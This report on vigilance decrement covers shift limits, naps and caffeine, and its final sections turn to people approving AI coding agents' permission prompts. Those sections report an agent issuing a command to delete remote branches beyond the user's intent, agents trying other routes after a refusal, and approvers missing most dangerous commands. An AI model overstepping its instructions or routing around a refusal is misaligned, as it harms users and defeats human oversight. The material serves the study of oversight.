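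Taylor-Phillips and colleagues conclude that programmes should let readers assess images from up to 200 women at a stretch if they wish. That is reasonable for qualified readers who set their own pace, can look at each image as long as they need and stop when they like. It doesn't justify making 200 a quota, and the results provide little evidence about work in which targets vanish or a machine sets the pace. They are, however, evidence against assuming that accuracy must fall after a certain number of items.

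### What existing rules limit

Regulators have nevertheless set firm limits, though on quite different things. The American rules for cytology, in which screeners search slides of cells for signs of cancer, cap the volume of work. As of August 2026, according to *Analytic Systems* in the eCFR, a continuously updated online version of the federal regulations, nobody may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours across all the laboratories where they work. Examining 100 slides must take at least eight hours, an average of at least 4.8 minutes per slide. Someone who screens for only four hours may examine up to 50.

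Under the national rule, 100 is an absolute maximum, and laboratories may not use it as a target. A supervisor must set each person's limit based on performance and reassess it at least every six months. The supervisor judges performance partly by the errors found in a second look at 10 percent of the cases the person called negative.

The text of the rule cites no study for the figure of 100, and other regulators have chosen different limits. In August 2026, *Pathology Proposed Revisions*, from New York State's public health laboratory, the Wadsworth Center, proposed a maximum of 80 gynecologic slides a day, or 100 of mixed types. Limits also vary with equipment. CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* reports that regulators allowed 200 slides a day with one device that helps screeners examine slides, and 170 with another. A screener using such a device may therefore examine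 up to twice as many slides in the same eight hours.

For American nuclear plants, eCFR's *Work hours*, current to July 2026, limits people whose work directly affects safety or security to 16 hours of work in any 24-hour period, 26 hours in any 48-hour period and 72 hours in any seven days. They must normally have 10 hours off between work periods and 34 consecutive hours off in every nine days. Plants must also either give them a minimum number of days off or keep their hours to an average of no more than 54 a week over a period of up to six weeks.

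A longer averaging period allows more long weeks in a row, even if the average stays the same. The Federal Register (2011), the US government's journal of rules and proposals, described a request from the nuclear industry to calculate the 54-hour weekly average over a calendar quarter. If an employee alternates between runs of 72-hour weeks and runs of 36-hour weeks, a six-week average allows three 72-hour weeks in a row, whereas a quarterly average would allow six.

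These limits seem to come more from precaution than from measurements of detection. According to a guide from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the rule carried over guidelines from the agency's Generic Letter 82-12 with limited changes. The limits therefore have a long history, but that history doesn't show that performance drops at the sixteenth or seventy-second hour. Protecting time for sleep is a sound reason to have them, but the rule allows a 16-hour day even when it ends in the middle of the night.

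In June 2026 the NRC proposed a broad revision of its security and fitness-for-duty rules. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the ordinary hour limits would remain, but a plant could use other fatigue controls instead for up to 60 days when outside events forced staff to stay on site. Long hours are most likely to build up in such an emergency, so protection against fatigue would depend heavily on the quality of those other controls.

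Air traffic control has a third kind of limit, on continuous time at the controller's position. Britain's long-standing scheme for controllers' hours set this limit at two hours, with breaks totalling at least 30 minutes. Where traffic was light and intermittent, controllers could work for up to four hours if they then took a proportionately longer break. The scheme adjusted the limit for workload, whereas the European airport rule does so only by exempting interrupted flows of images.

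Radar studies differ on whether and when detection declines. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a brief wartime report in which detection declined after 30 minutes among operators looking for submarines and after 45 minutes among those looking for aircraft. A later study mixed simulated data into live air traffic and found no decline among 16 operators. The two-hour limit may be a sensible precaution, but neither study shows that detection begins to fall after two hours.

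| Work | What the rule caps | Main limit | What the number rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cytology, United States | Items per day, with a minimum time | 100 slides in 24 hours, over at least 8 hours | Precaution for the maximum, measured errors for personal limits |
| Nuclear plants, United States | Hours per day and week | 16 in 24 hours, 72 in seven days | Mainly precaution, from older guidelines |
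| Air traffic control, British scheme | Continuous time on position | 2 hours, longer in light traffic | Mainly precaution |

Anyone who adopts one of these limits should also adopt its conditions. A limit of a hundred slides a day would protect much less without the eight-hour minimum, as would a limit of two hours on position without the half-hour of breaks.

### Planned naps

Sleep is the only remedy here that acts on sleep loss itself, and people can get some of it during a shift. *Crew Factors in Flight Operations IX* (Rosekind, Graeber and colleagues, 1994) reports a NASA test of this on long flights across the Pacific. Twelve pilots had a planned 40-minute rest in their seats, one at a time, during the quiet cruising part of each flight. Nine other pilots carried on with their usual duties.

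The resting pilots fell asleep on 93 percent of these occasions, after about six minutes on average, and slept for about 26 minutes. The researchers counted brief lapses towards sleep, visible as slower brain waves or slow eye movements, over the last 90 minutes of flight. They recorded 120 among the nine pilots who had not rested (about 13 each) and 34 among the 12 who had (about 3 each). The benefit lasted through descent and landing.

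The study is good evidence that a short nap can keep tired people alert for a while, though it was small and did not measure how well the pilots detected rare targets. The naps also did not remove the pilots' accumulated sleep debt. Naps can help people get through unavoidable night shifts, but people still need a full sleep afterwards.

People are often groggy and slow after waking, a state researchers call sleep inertia. Wilkinson and Stretton (1971) found that reaction time, arithmetic and coordination were particularly poor within 15 minutes of waking. The effect can be especially strong when a short sleep interrupts a long period awake, as it does on a night shift. The NASA schedule therefore allowed 20 minutes for recovery before pilots resumed their duties.

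A planned nap on this pattern takes up an hour of an eight-hour shift, and someone else has to cover the post throughout. People should not have to answer an alarm in the first minutes after waking unless nobody else can. The nuclear rule slightly encourages naps by letting plants exclude from working hours the part of a break that offers a reasonable opportunity and a suitable place for restorative sleep. All other breaks within a shift count as work. If an employer uses naps to justify a longer shift, the extra hours will cancel some of the benefit.

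### Capping hours or capping items

A cap on hours and a cap on items prevent different failures. Suppose a reviewer has six hours for reviewing in an eight-hour shift and needs two minutes to judge an item properly, which is enough time for 180 items. If 270 arrive, a cap on hours alone leaves the reviewer 80 seconds for each. With a cap of 180 items, the other 90 go to someone else or wait until the next day. On a quiet 12-hour night with 40 items, the cap on items never takes effect, although the reviewer may be struggling to stay awake.

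Every job with long or late shifts therefore needs a limit on hours. The limit should protect time for sleep between shifts and be stricter for night shifts. Ideally, it should count all work, including duties away from the screen and jobs for other employers, because tiredness from any of them carries over to the next session.

A daily limit on items is worth adding when people can clear a queue by looking at each item less carefully. It needs to be paired with a minimum working time, as in cytology. Otherwise the reviewer in the example could finish all 180 items in three hours by spending a minute on each. The minimum controls only the average pace, so a reviewer could still work slowly for one hour and rush through the next. At airports, hits fell when items arrived quickly during a long session, so a site with uneven demand should also limit the number of items per hour.

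A daily limit on the number of items also works only if the items take similar amounts of time. If some take one minute and others take five, 100 items could take anywhere from under two hours to more than eight. The cytology rule allows some slides with a small area of cells to count as half a slide. An employer with more varied items could assign each type a standard number of minutes and cap the total, but would need to revise those standards whenever a new tool changes how long the work takes.

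Speed is a poor guide to where to set the cap. English mammogram readers became a quarter faster while reading 200 women's mammograms, without clearly finding fewer cancers, so a person who speeds up is not necessarily missing more. Planted items or second reviews give better evidence, but they take time to accumulate. Suppose a cytology screener calls 90 slides a day negative and a colleague rechecks nine of them, for a total of 1,080 rechecks in six months (about 120 working days). If 1 percent of the negatives are wrong, the colleague will find about 11 errors, though chance could easily make it 5 or 17. That is enough to identify a screener who makes twice as many errors, but not one who makes a fifth more.

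The cap can also be too low, because spreading rare targets over too many people could leave each of them short of practice. English breast screening requires its readers to examine mammograms from at least 5,000 women a year. A smaller group with regular work and adequate sleep may well detect more than a larger group whose members each judge only a few items.

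## Caffeine and other drugs

Unlike rest breaks, task rotation and shift limits, caffeine does not take people away from the watch, and many people who work long or late hours already use it. It helps sleepy people respond faster and detect more targets, but there is much less evidence that it stops detection from falling during a session.

### How caffeine acts and how long it lasts

Adenosine builds up in the brain when people go without sleep. It attaches to receptors on nerve cells and dampens their activity, which makes people drowsy. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Acute caffeine supplementation as a nutrition-based strategy*, explain that caffeine occupies these receptors and so weakens adenosine's effect. Caffeine does not replace the missing sleep.

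*The Performance Effects of a Low Dose of Caffeine* (Robinson, 2002) reports that the caffeine level in the blood peaks 15 to 45 minutes after a person swallows caffeine. Caffeine gum works sooner. After the peak, the level halves about every four to six hours, or faster in smokers.

A cup of coffee contains about 65 to 110 mg of caffeine, and a cup of tea 40 to 60 mg, according to McLellan, Bell and colleagues (2003), in *The Impact of Caffeine on Cognitive and Physical Performance and Marksmanship*. If the level in the body halves every five hours, a night worker who takes 200 mg at 3 am and goes to bed at 8 am still has about 100 mg in the body at bedtime, roughly the amount in a cup of coffee.

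### Caffeine after three days without sleep

The best-known trial took place during "Hell Week", a stage of US Navy SEAL training. Tharion, Shukitt-Hale and colleagues (1997), in *The Use of Caffeine to Enhance Cognitive Performance, Reaction Time, Vigilance*, randomly assigned 68 trainees to 100, 200 or 300 mg of caffeine or a placebo. Lieberman and colleagues published the same trial as a journal article in 2002. The trainees had slept for only an hour and a half in 72 hours. About an hour after taking the pill, they watched a screen for 15 minutes and pressed a key when they saw a faint dot, which appeared about once a minute for two seconds.

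| Measure | Rested, before Hell Week | Placebo | 300 mg of caffeine | Restored share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 90% | 39.5% | 61% | 0.43 |
| Response time | 1.0 s | 1.5 s | 1.1 s | 0.8 |

The 300 mg dose of caffeine restored about four-fifths of the lost speed but less than half of the lost hits. These shares are approximate because the rested figures are averages over all the groups. Some of the extra hits may have come from faster reactions, because the computer counted any response after two seconds as a false alarm. A trainee who saw the dot but reacted too slowly therefore scored both a miss and a false alarm.

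False alarms were most common in the placebo group, so the trainees on caffeine did not gain hits by pressing the key more freely. False alarms did not fall steadily as the dose rose, since the 100 mg group made the fewest.

Tharion and colleagues wrote in their summary that both 200 and 300 mg of caffeine improved detection, but in direct comparisons only the 300 mg group had reliably more hits than the placebo group. That advantage remained eight to ten hours after the dose, although by then false alarms across all groups had roughly tripled since the first test. They recommended 200 mg because it improved performance on several other tests and carried less risk than higher doses.

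A second detection test in the same trial showed no significant benefit. Trainees wore a wrist monitor during training and had to press a button each time it sounded, about 20 times an hour. Many monitors failed, probably because they got wet, so this test could easily have missed a real effect.

Few employers will ever have staff as impaired as a trainee whose hit rate has fallen by 50 points. Someone who has lost two hours' sleep has much less detection performance to regain.

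### The pooled evidence on sleep loss

Wang and colleagues pooled seven randomised, placebo-controlled trials of caffeine in military settings, all involving sleep loss. Most doses were between 200 and 400 mg. Caffeine improved vigilance and response speed by an average of 0.73 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.50 to 0.96). If scores follow a normal curve, an average person on caffeine would do better than about 77 percent of people on placebo. The benefit was smaller for complex thinking (0.54) and for military tasks such as shooting and obstacle courses (0.45).

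The confidence interval is probably too narrow. Only five of the trials supplied results on vigilance and speed, and some supplied several results from the same people. Two of the trials also appear to have tested the same 20 soldiers, because the number of men, their average age, the doses and the dosing times all match. The pooled figure mixes hits, response times and lapses, so a manager can't convert it into a number of extra detections.

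*Caffeine improves reaction time, vigilance and logical reasoning* reports that, over several nights with little chance to sleep, soldiers on caffeine averaged 7.6 correct responses per test, compared with 4.8 for those on placebo. The two groups had scored the same beforehand. In *Caffeine maintains vigilance and improves run times during night operations* (2005), 31 Special Forces soldiers did 90-minute observation tasks in the field between 2 and 6 am. Those who chewed gum containing 200 mg of caffeine before each watch stayed vigilant.

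These results support caffeine as a short-term aid for tired people, but they come almost entirely from fit young men, and no trial lasted long enough to show what happens after months of night shifts.

### A higher level or a slower fall

Caffeine can raise detection throughout a session without slowing its decline. Suppose a watcher's hit rate drops from 80 to 70 percent over an hour without caffeine, and from 85 to 75 percent with it. The hit rate falls by 10 points either way, but the restored share at the end of the hour is 0.5, because caffeine makes up 5 of the 10 points lost without it.

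If caffeine raises performance without slowing its decline, the last 20 minutes of a long session will still be worse than the first 20, and the employer has no reason to allow longer sessions. The Navy trial can't show whether caffeine slows the decline because its hit rates are totals for the whole 15 minutes.

*Stimulant drugs and vigilance performance* (Koelega, 1993) reviewed earlier research on stimulants and found that caffeine, amphetamine and nicotine had often improved accuracy and speed, with negligible effects on false alarms. The evidence that a drug could prevent the decline in performance over time was strongest for amphetamine and nicotine. It is therefore safer to expect caffeine to raise overall performance than to prevent the decline.

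Caffeine had a similar benefit on a 12-minute laboratory watch that Temple and colleagues (2000) developed in *The Effects of Signal Salience and Caffeine on Performance, Workload, and Stress*. The task reproduces the decrement, workload and stress of watches lasting half an hour or more. Caffeine improved people's performance on it but did not reduce their stress. Caffeine may therefore help watchers detect more without making the work less unpleasant, so employers should not count on it to make a long session tolerable.

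Temple and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that keeping watch uses up a limited supply of attention. The caffeine result is weak evidence for this view, because a stimulant could also help someone whose attention has drifted out of boredom.

### People who are not short of sleep

Caffeine can also help rested people. McLellan and colleagues describe a study in which 200 mg improved the performance of rested military volunteers who watched a radar-like display for two hours. In another, volunteers on three hours of simulated sentry duty spotted targets faster after 200 mg, with no loss of shooting accuracy.

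Ordinary coffee has similar effects. *The Acute Effects of Caffeinated Black Coffee on Cognition and Mood* reports that healthy adults picked out target digits more accurately after regular coffee than after decaffeinated coffee, and responded faster after regular coffee than after a placebo drink. On a harder digit task, coffee again increased speed but had no clear effect on false alarms.

Caffeine does not improve performance in every task. Tharion and colleagues discuss an experiment by Loke and Meliska (1984) in which 195 or 325 mg of caffeine had no effect during a 90-minute watch. Tharion and colleagues suggest that there was little room for improvement, because targets made up 22 percent of the items and people detected about 90 percent of them. This explanation is plausible, but they offered it only after the result was known.

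In *Effects of caffeine intake and exercise intensity on executive and arousal vigilance*, people who took 5 mg of caffeine per kilogram of body weight (350 mg for a 70 kg person) responded faster and had fewer lapses during moderate exercise. Caffeine did not bring the same benefit when they had to detect rare signals.

### Does caffeine only reverse withdrawal?

In most trials, researchers ask participants to avoid caffeine beforehand, often overnight. Regular users may become drowsy and slow without it, since their brains have adapted to caffeine by producing more adenosine receptors. The trial would then be comparing people who have had caffeine with people in withdrawal. Caffeine would seem to improve performance even if it only returned regular users to the level they would have reached if they had never used it.

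If caffeine helped only by relieving withdrawal, regular users who have gone without it should start out worse than non-users. *Effects of repeated doses of caffeine on performance and alertness* tested 120 volunteers after a night without caffeine, 84 who regularly drank it and 36 who did not. It found no effect of overnight withdrawal on performance at 8 am, but caffeine improved vigilance two hours later at doses of only 1 or 2 mg per kilogram. With groups of this size, however, the study had an 80 percent chance of detecting a withdrawal effect only if the effect was at least half a standard deviation, so it could have missed a smaller one.

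In a companion experiment, people consumed caffeine as usual during the day. *Effects of repeated doses of caffeine on mood and performance* reports that a further 1.5 mg per kilogram in the evening still improved performance on several tasks. This is stronger evidence against the objection that caffeine only relieves withdrawal, because the people on placebo had not been deprived of their normal caffeine.

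In the Navy trial, the trainees' saliva contained at least as much caffeine just before they took the pill as it had before Hell Week, so Tharion and colleagues concluded that withdrawal was unlikely. The measurement supports their conclusion, but a single low reading before Hell Week doesn't prove that a trainee rarely drinks coffee.

McLellan and colleagues report that in several studies, people's usual caffeine intake made little or no difference to how much caffeine helped them. But Wang and colleagues warn that regular users often respond less and may need a higher dose. Both statements can be true if regular use weakens the effect too little for most trials to detect.

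Withdrawal probably exaggerates caffeine's benefit in some trials, but it can't explain the whole benefit. Employers should not ask regular coffee drinkers to give up caffeine just before a demanding watch, since any withdrawal would then occur during the watch. They also have no reason to urge caffeine on people who normally avoid it. Tharion and colleagues cite a study in which 400 mg made people who consumed little or no caffeine worse at scanning for targets.

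Repeated doses may also lose some of their effect within days. In one experiment, 24 young men took either 250 mg of caffeine or a placebo twice a day for two days. Caffeine made them more alert and better at an auditory vigilance task, but the effect on alertness weakened over the four doses. On the third day everyone received a placebo, and the men who had taken caffeine still did better. They showed no sign of withdrawal, although two days of use may be too short to cause it.

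### Amphetamine, nicotine and modafinil

According to Robinson, Mackworth also gave some of his watchers 10 mg of Benzedrine, a form of amphetamine, before they started the clock test, and it reduced the fall in detection. Koelega's review supports this finding, so the evidence for preventing the decrement itself is stronger for amphetamine than for caffeine.

Amphetamine also has more serious drawbacks. Tharion and colleagues note its potential for abuse and addiction, and British naval researchers warned during the Second World War against issuing Benzedrine daily like the rum ration. In most countries amphetamine is a controlled drug that employers can't legally hand out. A prescription for a medical condition is between the patient and a doctor, and gives the employer no reason to offer the drug to anyone else.

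Nicotine also improves detection and can prevent the decline over time, according to Koelega. The withdrawal objection applies here too, because nicotine may only restore the performance that smokers lose when they go without cigarettes. However, Koelega found that withdrawal did not explain all the benefits of these stimulants. Nicotine is still a poor workplace measure because it is highly addictive and smoking harms health. People who come to depend on nicotine may also be less vigilant without it.

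Modafinil is a prescription drug that promotes wakefulness. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* (Al-Shargie, Tariq and colleagues, 2019) describes small studies of pilots who stayed awake for 37 to 40 hours. The pilots felt more alert or reported fewer problems with alertness after doses of 100 or 200 mg. These studies provide little evidence on how many rare targets a watcher would find, because feeling alert is a poor substitute for a measured hit rate. The paper lists insomnia, headache, nausea and tremor among the possible side effects of drugs taken to improve attention, and notes that some of these drugs are not legally approved for this use.

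Consent is a problem with all three drugs. An employee whose supervisor suggests a drug may fear losing shifts or a promotion for refusing it, even when it is officially optional. The employee also suffers the side effects and loses sleep, while the employer gains the extra hours of work. An employer who needs staff to take prescription stimulants to complete their shifts should shorten the shifts or hire more people.

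### Caffeine compared with a rest break

None of the trials described here gave caffeine to one group and a rest break to another. Wang and colleagues list combining caffeine with short rest periods as a subject for future research. Mackworth tested both a half-hour break and Benzedrine on the clock test, but that comparison doesn't extend to caffeine.

In Helton and Russell's experiment, a break of under two minutes more than restored the sensitivity lost over a few minutes of watching. Among trainees in Hell Week, 300 mg of caffeine restored 43% of the hits lost over three days. These losses had different causes, so the larger recovery after a break doesn't show that a break would have helped the trainees more than caffeine did.

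The effects of breaks and caffeine are easy to confuse in workplaces because people often drink coffee during a break. If someone finishes a cup at the start of a ten-minute break, the caffeine will peak in their blood during the next work session. A manager who then measures a higher hit rate may credit the break with an improvement that came partly from the coffee.

A fair trial would test caffeine and a placebo, each with and without a break. Volunteers could drink regular or decaffeinated coffee, without knowing which, at least half an hour before the detection task. The researchers should record hits and false alarms in ten-minute periods to show whether caffeine improves detection throughout the session or slows its decline.

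### When caffeine is a reasonable aid

Caffeine is most useful for a temporary problem, such as an unexpected delay in relief or a first night shift after poor sleep. For someone who already tolerates caffeine, a sensible limit for a dose is 200 mg, or about two or three cups of coffee. Workers should decide for themselves whether to take it, and those who do should take it about half an hour before the difficult period. The usual session limits and breaks should stay in place, since a higher hit rate at the start doesn't prevent a decline later in a long session.

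Side effects are a reason for caution even at moderate doses. In the Navy trial, 7 of the 47 trainees on caffeine reported at least one side effect, most often nervousness or blurred vision, compared with 1 of the 16 on placebo. Blurred vision is a particular concern for someone searching a screen, though lack of sleep may have contributed to it.

Caffeine hides a need for sleep when people use it shift after shift. High doses can interfere with sleep, so someone who takes caffeine late in a night shift may sleep badly the next day and need more caffeine the following night. *Caffeine may disrupt the impact of real-time drowsiness on cognitive performance*, a small study of people kept awake, found that caffeine weakened the link between measured drowsiness and errors on a task that required holding back a response. Drowsy people on caffeine may therefore pass a short fitness-for-work test,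 but the caffeine may wear off before the shift ends.

The hit rate in the first ten minutes of a shift can help to show why someone performs poorly without coffee. Time on task cannot have lowered it much by then, so if the person does well only after coffee, the cause is more likely to be lack of sleep or caffeine withdrawal. The manager should then ask about sleep and check the roster before relying on more caffeine. If someone has been awake all night, it is safer to send them home to sleep and have a rested colleague take over the watch.

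## What happens to people who approve an agent's actions one after another

Many programmers now work with AI agents that ask permission before they act. A session can bring dozens of requests, nearly all of them harmless. The approver has to notice the rare dangerous one, much as a baggage screener has to notice a weapon, so a vigilance decrement seems likely too. Early evidence suggests that approvers refuse fewer dangerous commands as requests pile up. It also suggests that they approve most dangerous commands from the start, a problem that rest breaks can't fix.

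### How approving differs from watching

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, is a typical example. In its manual mode, it pauses before running a command or changing a file, and the user allows or refuses the action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a command that deserves refusal. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program), and the agent issued a command to delete branches on a remote server. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

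The command in this example is dangerous only because of what the user wanted, so the approver has to read it and compare it with the original instruction. Spotting a failed lamp in the Army experiments required no such interpretation. An approver who only glances at the request will miss the danger even when wide awake.

The request also stays on the screen until someone answers it, so a moment's inattention does little harm and the approver can take a break without finding a replacement. In this respect, approving is more like reading X-ray images or mammograms than watching a radar screen. As they went on, screeners and mammogram readers mostly became faster and less ready to report a problem, without a clear loss of ability, and approvers may well do the same.

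An approver wants the work finished, whereas a screener has no interest in whether a particular bag gets through. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and one complained that clicking every ten seconds defeats the purpose of a fast tool. Clinicians in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* similarly reported quickly dismissing computer alerts that appeared just as they opened a patient's chart for another purpose.

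Finally, approving is easier than refusing, because it takes one click and the work continues. An approver who refuses has to work out what is wrong and may have to redirect the agent, which may then try another route to the same result. Approvers can also avoid the task altogether. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62 percent of users have at some point bypassed permission prompts or told the program to stop asking about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts bypassed. A schedule that makes approving more tedious could therefore leave fewer people reviewing actions.

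### One dangerous command per session

The same announcement describes a direct measurement of approvers' hit rate. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, whatever the tester answered.

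Only 143 of about 1,050 testers (13.6 percent) refused the dangerous command, with a margin of sampling error of about two percentage points either way. Testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic also reports that ordinary users approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of plans, the outlines an agent submits before starting a task. The 97 percent approval rate doesn't show how often users miss dangerous actions, because most of the actions they approve are probably safe. If one action in a thousand is dangerous, a person who refuses 3 percent of all actions could be catching every dangerous one or none.

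The 39 percent figure for plans shows that users do reject an agent's proposals when they can review the whole approach. But people often reject a plan because they want something done differently, so the figure does not measure how well they spot danger.

### Why refusals fell during the session

The fall from 17 to 5 percent is consistent with a vigilance decrement, but it compares different people, because each tester met only one dangerous command. Anthropic does not say how it chose when the command appeared. If it appeared after a fixed number of minutes, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts would be the ones who clicked fastest, and they may have been careless from the start. Placing the command after a randomly chosen number of prompts would have avoided much of this problem.

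Chance is a less likely explanation. Anthropic does not report how many testers each percentage is based on, but a 12-point gap would be hard to attribute to chance even with 100 testers in each group.

Elapsed time increased along with the number of prompts, so an employer can't tell from this result whether to limit minutes or prompts. Fifty prompts take about eight minutes if they arrive every ten seconds and 50 minutes if they arrive once a minute. Anthropic also reports no test of a rest break, so nobody knows whether the testers' refusals would have recovered after one.

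The announcement also omits how many harmless commands the testers refused. Without that false alarm rate, it is impossible to distinguish a stricter criterion for refusing commands from poorer judgement or a failure to read the prompt. Many testers probably approved the command without reading it closely, since it was clearly dangerous, but the published figures cannot confirm this.

The setting may have lowered the hit rate, because the testers were not working on their own projects and a deleted file would not have harmed them. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 30.8 percent of respondents said they were more careful at work than on personal projects, which suggests that people pay more attention when more is at stake. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. It is unclear which effect was stronger.

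Anthropic also had a commercial interest in a low human score, because it was announcing that an automated check would replace manual approval by default on most plans. It reported that this check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a commentary on the announcement, the programmer Willison (2026) accepts that people tire of confirming actions. But he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claim that the check stops attacks hidden in material the agent reads.

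An experiment by Yan, described by Salerno and colleagues, provides some independent support for the finding that people approve actions they should refuse. In the experiment, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions, and they explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond what the agent should have done.

Even if the whole fall in the hit rate from 17 to 5 percent is a true decrement, it accounts for only about one in eight of the misses late in a session. Of every 100 dangerous commands that appear late, people approve 95, and they would have approved 83 of those early in the session too. The decline adds the other 12. A break with a restored share of 1 would bring the hit rate back to 17 percent. Screeners in the airport study by Meuter and Lacherez started at 94 percent, so there was much more detection for a schedule to protect.

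### What programmers report and what they miss

Salerno and colleagues followed their interviews with a survey of 115 practitioners, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

| Statement about permission requests | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| I pay close attention to them | 70.1% |
| I read them carefully | 47.7% |
| I have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| My attention is limited or has declined | 25.2% |
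| I approve by default | 20.6% |

These answers probably overstate how careful users are. Far more respondents said they paid close attention than said they read carefully, and people tend to overrate their own diligence. The respondents were also volunteers recruited through professional contacts and online communities, so they may have thought about permissions more than most users.

The survey doesn't show a vigilance decrement in the usual sense, because "over time" can mean months of using an agent. A person whose care has faded over months will not regain it in a ten-minute break. Many respondents also deliberately gave some requests more attention than others, with 76.6 percent saying they checked more carefully when the agent wanted to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6 percent when a request was unexpected. This is a sensible way to save effort, but it gives little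 protection against a dangerous command that looks routine.

The interviews suggest several reasons for inattention. One programmer found it exhausting to read every request. Another stopped caring once the requests became familiar, and a third approved them without much thought when rushing to deliver something. A rest might help the exhausted programmer, but it would not make familiar requests more interesting or reduce time pressure.

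An experiment on checking an agent's finished work shows that effort alone is not enough. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people use a coding agent to write six short Python functions. In two tasks the code was correct, in two it contained an error that an automatic test exposed, and in two it contained a silent defect, an error that the test missed. Participants knew that the test covered only basic functions. They could read the code, try their own examples or question the agent before accepting its work.

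Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39 percent). They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 percent of the cases they missed, so asking approvers how confident they are is a poor way to check on them.

In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant had done at least one check beyond the required test. But in 23 cases the checking was only general, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own code. In five others, participants produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it. People who fixed a defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who did not.

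Programming skill also seemed to matter. Advanced programmers fixed 57 percent of silent defects, compared with 17 percent for beginners, though one group had only seven people and the other six. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

Participants caught 10 of 36 silent defects in the first three tasks and 18 of 35 in the last three. In between, the researchers showed them how their first three solutions had done. The improvement remained after the researchers adjusted for differences between tasks, though practice may explain part of it. The result supports the idea that telling people what they missed can help even without rest.

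However, the agent made errors in four of the six tasks, so participants had much more reason to be suspicious than most approvers do. They also judged whole pieces of work instead of a stream of single commands. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people check an agent than of how long they can keep doing it.

### Fatigue, habituation and low expectation of harm

An approver may miss a dangerous command because of fatigue or habituation, among other reasons, and these call for different remedies. Fatigue occurs when the effort of reading and judging wears down the person's attention, and rest should restore it. Habituation occurs when the person responds less to a prompt because it has become familiar. A break may partly reverse this, but the prompt looks the same afterward.

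The third reason is that the approver thinks the next request is almost certainly safe, and is usually right. Suppose one command in a thousand is dangerous and it takes 20 seconds to read a command properly. Even a perfect reader would spend about five and a half hours reading for each dangerous command found. A person who decides that this isn't worth the time is making a judgement about risk, and may make the same judgement when well rested.

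The table shows what each cause would predict. Nobody has yet tested these predictions on approvers.

| Cause | After a ten-minute break | After risky requests get a new appearance | After planted commands with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Refusals recover | Little change | Small gain from extra motivation |
| Habituation | Partial recovery at most | Refusals rise, at least for a while | Some gain |
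| Low expectation of harm | Little change | Little change, unless the new look signals real risk | Refusals rise |

Anthropic's testers approved about 83 percent of dangerous commands early on, so fatigue from the session can't explain those approvals. They may have been used to approval prompts from earlier work, or expected no harm in a test environment. The rarity of dangerous commands would have reinforced that expectation. Screeners also miss more targets when targets are rare.

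Dissanayake and colleagues found a further sign that expectations matter. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the task came straight after one with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. A single success may have been enough to make people relax. This evidence is tentative, because only six people contributed to the second figure, and participants fixed about the same share of defects before meeting a visible failure (39 percent) as afterwards (40 percent).

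*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) is a much larger study. It used patient records from a network of community health centres in and around New York City, and covered 112 primary care clinicians over three and a half years. In that time, the clinicians' software showed them almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. Clinicians could accept or override each alert, and overriding was usually easier. They typically accepted about a fifth of the reminders and fewer than 1 percent of the drug warnings.

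The researchers compared two explanations. If clinicians were overloaded with information, they would accept fewer alerts when they had more work, more complicated work or more uninformative alerts. If they had become desensitised, they would respond well to a new alert at first, then less well over time.

Clinicians were 30 percent less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit. On this estimate, a clinician who accepts 20 percent of reminders would accept 14 percent with one more per visit and about 10 percent with two more. Clinicians were also 10 percent less likely to accept a reminder for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. The number of patients or visits per year made no difference.

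These results suggest that needless alerts do more harm than a heavy workload. Removing unnecessary prompts might therefore help approvers more than adding breaks. But the study compared clinicians' long-term averages and did not follow anyone through a working day, so it can't rule out fatigue that builds up over an hour and disappears after a rest.

Ancker and colleagues found little sign that clinicians became desensitised to reminders, but they examined only six new ones. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, a flu vaccination reminder, probably because more patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere. This is weak evidence against habituation, because the clinicians saw thousands of reminders a year and may already have been used to them. In an earlier study they cite, the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50 to 35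 percent over 36 weeks.

Clinicians also tended to repeat their earlier answers. When a reminder was repeated for the same patient, they overrode it 88 percent of the time if they had overridden it at first, and 52 percent of the time if they had accepted it. Many of these repeated answers were probably correct, though the researchers did not judge individual cases. The risk for an approver is that a dangerous command may closely resemble a safe one they have already allowed.

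### What parole rulings teach about judging breaks from records

An employer who compares logged approvals from just before and just after breaks can misjudge the effect of the breaks, as a well-known study of judges shows. In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) analysed 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges, mostly on requests for parole. Two food breaks divided each day into three sessions. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favour fell from about 65 percent at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65 percent after the break.

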